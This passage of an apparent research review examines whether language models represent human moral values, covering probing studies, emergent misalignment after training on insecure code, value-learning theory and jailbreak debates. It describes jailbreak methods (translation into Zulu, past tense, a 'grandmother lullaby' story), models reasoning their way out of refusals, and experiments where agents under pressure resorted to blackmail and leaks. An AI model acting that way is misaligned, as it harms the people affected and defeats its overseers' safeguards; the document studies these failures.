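Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested the harder distinction, between good and bad within the same concern. They used a large set of everyday actions, each judged by one person, and divided each concern into a good and a bad category, such as care and harm. In 23 models with 0.6 to 235 billion weights, they averaged the activations for the clearest examples in each category and calculated the cosine between the averages of opposite categories. A negative cosine means the two averages lie in opposing directions from the overall average.

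| Opposite categories | Average cosine | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

In most models, then, the typical caring act and the typical harmful act lie on the same side. This is probably because people who help and people who hurt both appear in sentences about injury, illness and children.

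Li and colleagues also fitted linear readouts to people's graded judgments in all ten categories. The best explained 26 per cent of the variance. We don't know how much a perfect readout could explain, because a single person's judgment includes quirks that no model could predict from the sentence. An overlap between averages also doesn't show that the model merges any two acts, since two groups of points can have nearby centres and still be easy to separate along another direction.

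*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with more extreme cases. The researchers subtracted the average activations for 48 very bad actions from those for 48 very good ones. The positions of 464 other moral scenarios along the resulting direction correlated with people's ratings of those scenarios. The researchers also asked models to rate 17 acts, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine. Across various wordings, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.99.

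The same models often confused moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. Cho and colleagues rewrote the description of each act with different numbers of grammatical errors and asked for ratings of the grammar from −10 to 10. One Qwen model gave −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Its ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. The large commercial models mostly avoided this mistake, but several still rated objects as less valuable when they appeared next to a wrongful act.

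Reversing the moral direction in the Qwen model's activations raised the correlation between its ratings of objects' value and their real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, although it was wrongly using it to rate economic value. Its moral ratings remained accurate, so the model had not merged moral and economic value into one concept.

### What accurate probes leave open

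For most of the directions in these studies, there is weaker evidence that the models use them. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a concern's direction changed text about that concern more than other text, and that adding the direction had the opposite effect. But Reblitz-Richardson did not repeat this with random directions, and the largest effects came from unusually strong interventions.

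Li and colleagues found that a model's moral verdicts can improve without much change in which cases it represents as similar. They trained four models to prefer answers that matched people's moral judgments, which quickly raised accuracy to between 69 and 78 per cent. Meanwhile, the correlation between the similarities among cases in the models and those implied by human judgments stayed at about 0.05. Measuring only the verdicts or only the similarities could therefore miss part of what a model has learned.

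A probe can be both accurate and causally relevant even when the model merges some acts that people judge differently. Suppose a test set of 1,000 acts includes 20 pairs like shaving an elder's beard and cutting it off to shame him. If the model merges the two acts in every pair, the probe must give both the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong. If it is right about all the other acts, it is still 98 per cent accurate.

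### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can reveal which behaviours it treats as related. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

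One possible explanation is that models have a general dimension of good and bad. Insecure code, dangerous medical advice and praise for dictators have little in common except that people disapprove of them, so a model that learns to produce one and then produces the others may have learned to be bad. If value concepts are shapeless, it is hard to see what else could connect these cases. Cho and colleagues similarly suspect that the training flips one or more value directions, and that this affects many behaviours at once because different kinds of value lie close together, but they have not yet tested this.

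Nadaf's experiments suggest a different explanation, that the model infers who is speaking. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-weight model the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description. The differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated domains, including code and sport. They scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, while random directions would score less than 0.001.

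Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad examples. The rate of misaligned answers was 0 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent without the removal, and removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without any training on bad examples, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been no bad behaviour to generalise.

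Third, the spread may be a by-product of training, which changes some directions that happen to govern unrelated behaviour. Some of Nadaf's results fit this account. The first training step on ordinary, harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. Insecure code pushed only about 7 per cent harder than the same code with an educational purpose. After training, the models that had seen the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the others, so the contrast that Betley's team found did not appear in this model's behaviour. But spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains produced more misalignment, which is easier to explain if each domain serves as further evidence about the speaker.

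A model might also stop acting as an assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the sparse features that changed most during such training. Most had no obvious connection with alignment. Among those that did, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. Sarcasm and role-play are not bad in themselves, so this pattern fits a change of character better than a simple reversal of good and bad.

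### Separating the speaker from the act

The evidence makes it likely that something in language models connects bad behaviour across domains before any harmful training begins, but it is less clear that this is a dimension of good and bad. "Dangerously reckless" is a criticism, so Nadaf's directions could include a general evaluation as well as information about the speaker.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could write texts in which a villain and a decent person each describe a kind act and a cruel one, then check whether the directions that change in emergent misalignment follow the speaker or the act. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) defines two directions that would be useful here, one for giving harmful answers and one for describing oneself as misaligned. If both reflected a single dimension of good and bad, they should nearly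 coincide.

The explanation from Cho and colleagues also predicts that if training on insecure code flips the moral direction in a model that confuses morality with grammar, the model should rate well-formed sentences about wicked acts as more grammatical than it did before. The speaker explanation gives no particular reason to expect this.

Even clear proof of a general good–bad dimension would only slightly strengthen the case for supervenience. A single number can rank acts from good to bad, but it can't distinguish cruelty from unfairness, and two acts that people judge differently might get the same number.

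### A direct test for merged pairs

The most direct test would start with pairs of situations that differ by a few words but that people judge differently. A researcher would record the model's activations for both situations in each pair and look for pairs whose activations are unusually close. They would have to search for near matches because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that exact matches almost never occur.

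"Close together" needs a standard of comparison, since any small edit changes the activations slightly. One option is to divide the distance between x and y by the typical distance for edits of the same size that leave the verdict alone, such as changing the day of the week:

r(x, y) = |h(x) − h(y)| / typical distance for a harmless edit

If r is well below 1, the morally important change has moved the activations less than a trivial one would. This is a reason to suspect that the model misses the distinction, but not proof, because later layers might amplify a tiny difference. A large difference isn't conclusive either, since it might reflect only the choice of words.

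The next step is to estimate how much information about the verdict is missing. Suppose we show a readout the activations for both members of a pair in random order, and it has to say which act people judge worse. Before it sees them, there is exactly one bit of uncertainty. Let L be the average log loss of the best readout in a family chosen in advance, tested on new pairs. H(V|X) is again the uncertainty that people's disagreement leaves, so the estimate is:

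missing information = L − H(V|X)

For example, if 95 per cent of people agree about each pair, H(V|X) is 0.286 bits, and the text provides the other 0.714. If the readout's loss is 0.60 bits, about 0.31 bits are missing, or 44 per cent of what the text provides. As in the earlier analysis of prediction, this total includes both what the activations lack and what the readout fails to extract. We can partly separate the two by training another network on the same labelled pairs to judge the text directly. If that network does much better, the missing information is not due to a shortage of labels.

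Finally, to test whether the model uses the difference, the researcher could copy the activations for y into the model while it processes x, one layer at a time, and see whether its verdict changes to the one it gives for y.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the measurements. Researchers can use a random sample to estimate how often pairs are nearly merged. If none of 300 random pairs is, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of pairs from that source are. But the most worrying mergers are probably rare, so researchers should also ask people to invent pairs they expect the model to confuse. Researchers should record the activations at every token, not just the last.

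Li and colleagues come closest to the test, but they compare whole categories of acts. Cho and colleagues present the same act in several wordings, which is a good way to measure the effect of harmless edits. The altered scenarios by Schröder and colleagues, which include the elder's beard, already have human ratings. Running the test on these scenarios with a model whose activations can be inspected would show whether failures like GPT-4o-mini's begin in the activations or only in the step from activations to answers.

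### Verdicts from more than one society

Any such test relies on someone's value judgements, and a model may preserve the distinctions of one society better than those of another. Yu and colleagues warn that training mostly on English text can bias models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The models they studied came from both Western and Chinese developers, but all the vignettes and Reddit posts were in English, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the models represent Chinese moral distinctions.

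A cross-cultural version of the merged-pair test would use pairs whose difference matters in one society but not in another. Suppose people in one society think it insulting to greet a grandfather by his first name, while people in another see nothing wrong with it. If a model encodes that greeting and a respectful one almost identically, its state may determine the second society's verdicts but not the first's. Researchers could estimate the missing information separately for each society, using the same number of labelled pairs and taking each society's own level of disagreement as H(V|X).

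They would also have to run the test in the original languages. In French, a defendant who addresses a judge as "tu" instead of "vous" is being rude. Both words become "you" in English, so a careless translation would remove the distinction before the model processed the text.

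## What follows for value learning

Value learning means getting an AI system to acquire human values from data, feedback or its own model of people. Most methods start from a model that already represents situations. How likely they are to work depends on the answers to four questions about that model, and the table shows what follows from a "no" to each question.

| If the answer is no | What feedback can still do | What feedback can't do | What would help |
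|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model's state determine the value? | Teach an average verdict on the merged cases | Separate those cases while the latents stay fixed | Changing the latents, or adding information to the input |
| Is there a simple readout? | Identify the right readout, given enough labels | Find it cheaply | More labels, a better search or more human-like latents |
| Do other models use the same code? | Fit a readout for one model | Make that readout work in the next model | A translation between the models, or new labels for each |
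| Does the model act on the value? | Improve its verdicts when someone asks | Guarantee that its actions follow those verdicts | Training and testing on actions |

### Merged, tangled and unshared distinctions

Suppose a developer freezes a model's latents and fits a readout to people's ratings, which are 1 for a gift and −1 for a theft. If the latents are the same for both, the readout has to give both the same score. When 90 per cent of the rated examples are gifts, the score with the smallest squared error is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the system will rate every theft almost as highly as people rate a gift. More ratings would only bring the score closer to 0.8. The developer could also train the earlier layers, but that won't help if the input doesn't show whether the owner agreed.

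Language models rarely encode two texts identically, so a more realistic problem is that they encode them almost identically. If two states are a distance δ apart, a weighted sum can score them 1 and −1 only if its weight vector has a norm of at least 2/δ, which is 200 for δ = 0.01. Training methods often penalise large weights because such weights also amplify irrelevant variation. A learner may therefore fail to separate two acts even though the model encodes them differently.

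When a distinction is present but tangled, the difficulty is getting enough examples and finding the right rule. Model 3, the imaginary model in which consent is stored in a check digit, has about two million possible states. A learner that allows every possible readout learns nothing about the states it hasn't seen. But if it considers only rules of the form "an odd number of these digits are 1", thirty random labeled examples will almost always rule out all but one. Finding that rule can still be hard. With a thousand digits and one label in ten wrong, a few thousand labels would be enough to identify the rule, but no known method could find it in a practical amount of time.

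*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an exact condition under which feedback can identify a reward function, which scores a system's answers. A class of reward functions "shatters" a set of d prompts, each with two possible answers, if, whichever answer to each prompt we mark as good, some function in the class gives every good answer 1 and every other answer 0. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set exists, and the class is learnable, in the paper's sense, only if this dimension is finite. The dimension is at most 4,096 if each function applies a threshold to a weighted sum of 4,096 activations, but it is infinite if the class contains every function on an infinite set of states.

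*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) provides some direct evidence about whether models share value representations. The researchers studied 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. For each value, they computed a direction by subtracting a model's average activations for responses that oppose the value from its average for responses that support it. They then measured how similar the directions were for every pair of values. These patterns of similarity had an average correlation of 0.84 across four models from two developers, each prepared for two kinds of training.

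This evidence is more relevant to values than the comparisons based on captioned photographs. But it doesn't show that the models use the same directions, so each model may still need its own readout. The directions also concern how a model responds, which may differ from how it judges other people's acts.

### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

Even a learner that merges nothing can get someone's values wrong if it assumes that the person represents the world as it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour.

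In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues simulated this with mazes that contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks had notches that people could walk through, but some simulated people treated every block as solid. A standard learner assumed that everyone planned with the true map T. A second learner inferred the reward R together with the map T̃ that the person was using:

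P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but did not notice the notches, and could reach pink in only one of three mazes. The standard learner confidently concluded that the person preferred yellow, while the second learner correctly inferred that the person preferred pink. When the person understood notches, the second learner did about as well as the standard one.

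The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how much performance a learner can lose by ignoring the person's map:

gap ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, R_max is the largest possible reward, and D measures the greatest mismatch between the two maps. If someone thinks an open passage is blocked, D takes its maximum value of 2. When γ is at least one half, the formula's upper limit is then at least as large as the largest possible gap, so it rules out no possible gap in mazes like these. The simulations are better evidence of the problem.

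Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70 per cent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the second learner and 0.76 with those of the standard one, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches, and that walkers always chose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

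The standard learner's map contained every distinction it needed, but the learner failed because it didn't represent what the person had noticed. This is related to the pointers problem, since people act on their own model of the world.

A follow-up, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), argues more broadly that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone tries to align their values. In one example, a young child thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one containing the same amount, so the child and an adult may disagree about how to divide the juice fairly. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also argues for aligning concepts first, warning that feedback otherwise attaches labels to states the receiver can't process.

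However, "prerequisite" seems too strong. A learner with different concepts could still learn human verdicts from direct labels if its latents determined those verdicts and it could find the mapping from latents to verdicts. The maze results support the narrower claim that a learner needs a model of people's concepts when it infers their values from their behavior.

### Human-like similarity and safe learning

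More human-like latents could also reduce the feedback a learner needs. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated the actions on ten scales: morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, social status and popularity. Other people rated how similar the actions were to each other.

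The researchers obtained similarity ratings for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning agent as a fixed representation. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a noisy score based on people's ratings. It learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

The agent predicts the value of a new action from the values of the actions it has tried, giving more weight to similar ones. In matrix form:

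ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

The list y contains the scores received so far, K holds the similarities among the actions tried, and K* holds their similarities to the new actions. If two new actions have the same similarities to every action the agent has tried, they get the same prediction whatever the feedback was.

Agents with more human-like similarities generally earned higher scores on the new actions. For nine of the ten scales, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities. During learning, the correlations with average score were weaker, from 0.08 to 0.36. On some scales, the more human-like agents chose slightly more actions rated below 50 out of 100. Wynn and colleagues report that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the more human-like agents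 chose far fewer very bad actions.

A control experiment compared people's similarity ratings with a representation based only on the length of each description. When learning morality, the agent with the human ratings took about 38 immoral actions in 1,000 steps, compared with 594 for the agent with the length-based representation. When the score was the length of the description, the length-based representation worked better during learning.

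These results concern how easily an agent can learn values, not whether its state determines them. They probably overstate how much human-like representations help in general. People may have rated two actions as similar partly because both were wrong. If so, the ratings already contained some of the values the agent had to learn. The very small p-values seem to come from counting repeated runs with the same model as separate evidence, although there were only 20 models.

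Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose the actions directly. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action, so the task was too easy to reveal much. The correlation between human-like similarities and average score was only 0.1. Li and colleagues later found that training improved models' moral verdicts while hardly changing which cases they represented as similar, which also suggests that human-like similarity is helpful but not necessary.

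### Can feedback select values a model already represents?

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how ordinary training might produce a system that pursues human values. Feedback is only a proxy for those values, so a system that fits it perfectly will learn what earns approval instead. But if the system has already learned a simple embedding of human values from predicting the world, further training could make it score well just by connecting its choices to that embedding, using human values as a proxy for the feedback.

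This requires feedback good enough to pick out the values, but too poor for the system to work out how people produced it. Wentworth admits that there may be no such middle range. A hypothetical calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that specifying the readout for values takes 1,000 bits, specifying a readout that predicts the feedback exactly takes 11,000, and raters make a predictable mistake in 2 per cent of cases. With fewer than about 1,000 yes-or-no ratings, the data can't single out the values. After that, the values readout is the better explanation at first because it takes 10,000 fewer bits to specify, but its failure to predict the mistakes adds an average of 0.14 bits per rating. After about 71,000 ratings, the added bits exceed the 10,000 saved, and the feedback readout becomes the better explanation.

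Random mistakes do not close the window, because neither readout can predict them. But a model trained on many texts about people may already represent what a rater would approve of. If the feedback readout were only 100 bits longer than the values readout, it would be favored after about 700 ratings, before the data had singled out the values. Better knowledge of people therefore supports the first half of Wentworth's argument but could undermine the second.

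If a simple embedding exists, Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that a system becomes aligned in this way. He puts the overall chance of success at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well. This process also selects systems that only look good, so he expects deception, which need not be intentional, to be the most likely failure. If the approach worked, the system would have a basically correct model of human values and could help align its successors.

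Evidence since 2020 supports the first half of the argument better than the second. Language models predict many everyday moral judgments well, and some of their latents track moral distinctions. In February 2026, Andreoletti argued in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* that feedback has nevertheless failed to make models follow even a simple moral rule, citing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse.

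Andreoletti's argument focuses on clear cases, such as requests for help attacking someone or making nerve agents. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple and common in training text. Raters do not reward such help, and companies have strong reasons to prevent it. Yet people have got around models' refusals by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or hiding it in a computer file. Andreoletti concludes that training taught the models narrow substitutes for the rule, which worked only on familiar kinds of request.

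Commenters replied that this shows alignment is imperfect, not absent. One argued that a language model can simulate many characters, and that some jailbreaks replace a well-behaved assistant with another character. Other jailbreaks deceive the assistant, as when a user asks for a dangerous recipe that a late grandmother supposedly sang as a lullaby. An assistant that falls for this is gullible, but its response may still depend on moral considerations. Andreoletti answered that the safety of the whole system is what matters, so training would also have to make the good character dominate under attack. Another commenter pointed out that some jailbreaks are strings of apparent nonsense, which can't work by giving the model a false moral excuse.

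The replies are persuasive about jailbreaks that use false stories, but not about those that use translations or nonsense. Even so, the argument counts more against the claim that alignment is easy than against Wentworth's estimate, which already made failure much more likely than success. To learn why each jailbreak works, researchers could train a readout to detect harm in ordinary requests, then apply it during a successful jailbreak. If the readout still detected harm, the model would be representing the harm and helping anyway. If it did not, the jailbreak might have hidden the harm from the model, or only from the readout.

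### Too many things called human values

Even if feedback selects an abstraction that the model already has, we would still have to ask which one. Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, objects that people use many languages to talk about each other, and more than one abstraction in them gets called "human values". If none of these abstractions is natural, we can't expect an AI system to share the one we mean. But if any is natural, he thinks nearly all of them probably are, and they may even form a continuum. Developers would then have to choose examples carefully to separate the right abstraction from its neighbours.

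*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, because more learning algorithms favour them or because models represent them more simply. It guesses that the most natural one is a minimal latent underlying the values we would ideally want a powerful system to pursue, rather than those values themselves. A commenter objected that this seems to concede the problem, since the system would learn something other than what we want. A defender then said that the minimal model captures what different models of human values have in common and would be safe to optimise, but gave no argument for its safety.

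Steiner's objection seems stronger than the reply. We may be able to use naturalness to predict which abstraction a system is likely to use, but not to decide which one it ought to use. Supervenience doesn't help us decide that either, because what people say they value, what they would endorse on reflection and what raters reward are all functions of a model's state if that state preserves enough information.

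Extra feedback separates two candidates only if it includes cases where they disagree. If they disagree about one ordinary case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37 per cent chance of missing every disagreement. About 3,000 labels would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Developers could use far fewer labels by searching for disagreements and asking people about those cases, but people would still have to decide which verdict was right.

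### Preferences do not supervene on behaviour

Inferring values from behaviour involves an even deeper ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation. It has to explain this policy, π, with a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions:

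p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits the person's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the person's policy π. If Ana returns a lost wallet, for example, that act and all her other behaviour are compatible with very different accounts of her values and biases.

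| Ana's planner | What Ana wants |
|---|---|
| Pursues her goals fairly well, with ordinary human biases | To be honest, among other things |
| Does the reverse of what that planner would do | The exact opposite of all that |
| Follows a fixed script whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does |

Choosing the simplest account does not single out the first one, which most people would find reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that the last two accounts are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can construct either of them from the policy alone. The second account is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs. They also conjecture that the first account is considerably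 more complex than the simplest ones, because it must specify every human bias. The comparison between the first two accounts does not depend on this conjecture.

Two people could therefore behave identically in every situation while wanting opposite things, so preferences do not supervene on behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. In the maze experiment, the researchers supplied one by telling participants that walkers always choose the goal they prefer if they think they can reach it.

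This result does not rule out learning values from text. People often write about each other's wants and mistakes, for example by saying that someone ate the cake out of weakness and regretted it. A language model can learn how people make these judgements and make similar ones about new cases. Writing is also behaviour, so treating such statements as sincere and usually correct is a normative assumption. But people already share this assumption, and it seems much safer than assuming that everyone acts rationally.

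Even small errors in separating what people want from how they pursue it may matter. Someone might want a ticket only because it lets them see a play. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a simple example that, if a standard learner treats such means as ends, maximising the reward it learns can lead to severe misalignment.

Researchers do not always make clear what they want systems to learn. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment. Most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. A preference between two answers is useful evidence about a person's values, but a learner has to interpret it.

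### Does a readout survive further training?

Developers often continue to train a model after someone has found a readout in it. If training changes the activations for a situation from h to h′, an old linear readout changes its score by:

w · h′ − w · h = w · (h′ − h)

The readout still works if training leaves this quantity small, even if the activations change a lot in other directions. It may fail if training rotates the whole space, even though the model contains as much information as before.

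In each of the four models Liu and colleagues studied, the similarities between values under one training method correlated with those under the other at 0.82 to 0.89, so the relations between values seem fairly stable. This evidence is indirect, because rotating the representations would leave these relations unchanged and still ruin a readout. Researchers should therefore test the old readout itself on new labels.

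Training can also change which values a model follows. Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on 49 of the values and tested every copy on all 66, in situations where two values called for different actions. Similarities between the activation-based directions predicted which other values would become stronger or weaker with a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarities between written descriptions of the values. The highest possible correlation for this kind of prediction was about 0.89, so much remains unexplained. A developer who strengthens one value therefore can't rely on its description to predict how others will change. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

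The later training need not concern values. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that after harmless training on mathematics or computer code, models that reason in text before answering sometimes reasoned their way out of refusing, for example by assuming without evidence that a user had good intentions. A readout for harm might give different answers before and after this reasoning, because the model's description of the situation had changed.

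The risk is greater if developers use the readout as a reward. Training will then favour any change that raises the score, including changes to the activations that leave the model's actions as bad as before. Fitting a new readout after each round of training would reveal ordinary drift. To detect this kind of gaming, developers would also need people to judge a sample of the model's actions.

### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

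A readout can be accurate and stable while the model acts against it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company, with access to email and sensitive information, and gave them harmless business goals. When those goals came under pressure, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks to competitors or similar acts. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), some models acknowledged the ethical violation in their reasoning and went ahead anyway.

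*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures how often this happens when agents are under pressure to meet performance targets. After a model behaved badly, the researchers asked the same model, acting separately as a judge, to assess what it had done. The table shows some results from an updated version.

| Model | Runs with serious misconduct | Runs the same model judged unethical |
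|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 49 | 46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.1 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | None to judge |

Seven of the eleven models condemned at least 82 per cent of their own misconduct, so they probably do not lack the relevant distinctions. This does not establish that they represented the acts as wrong while performing them, because the judge assessed a finished run. We would also need to know how often each model condemned acceptable runs, since a judge that condemned everything would score 100 per cent.

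*Principled Under Pressure* makes a closer comparison by giving a model the same options in two separate conversations, once as an observer who judges them and once as the agent who has to choose. It then compares the agent's choice with the observer's judgment, which serves as the standard. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks separately whether reporting someone is right, whether people do report in that situation, and whether the model would. This matters because a model that declines to report might be imitating what it expects people to do rather than ignoring a moral judgment.

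Similar gaps occur inside models on tasks that are not about morality. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used medical cases written by doctors, some of which described hazards to patients. A linear readout from a small Qwen model ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, which is misleading because the two numbers measure different things. A model could rank cases almost perfectly and still miss many hazards if it flagged only the most extreme ones. Still, the activations clearly contained information that the model did not use well in its answers, and the paper reports that methods for intervening on the model's internals failed to correct the errors.

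People show the same gap between judgment and action. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that answers about hypothetical moral problems often differ from what people do, and that professional ethicists may behave no better than others. A model with this gap may therefore still have human concepts, but questionnaires are a poor test of how an agent will behave.

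To find the cause, researchers could apply a readout for wrongness at each step while an agent acts. If the readout is high just before the misconduct, the model represents the wrong, but other considerations outweigh it. More examples of right and wrong would then help little, and training would have to make the model's choices depend on that representation. If the readout becomes high only when someone asks for a judgment, the model may not be assessing its actions as it works, and prompting it to do so might be enough. *Principled Under Pressure* finds that post-training, the training that follows text prediction, determines whether models act on their own moral judgments. This is encouraging because developers control post-training, but to know whether it has worked, they must test what models do as well as what they say.
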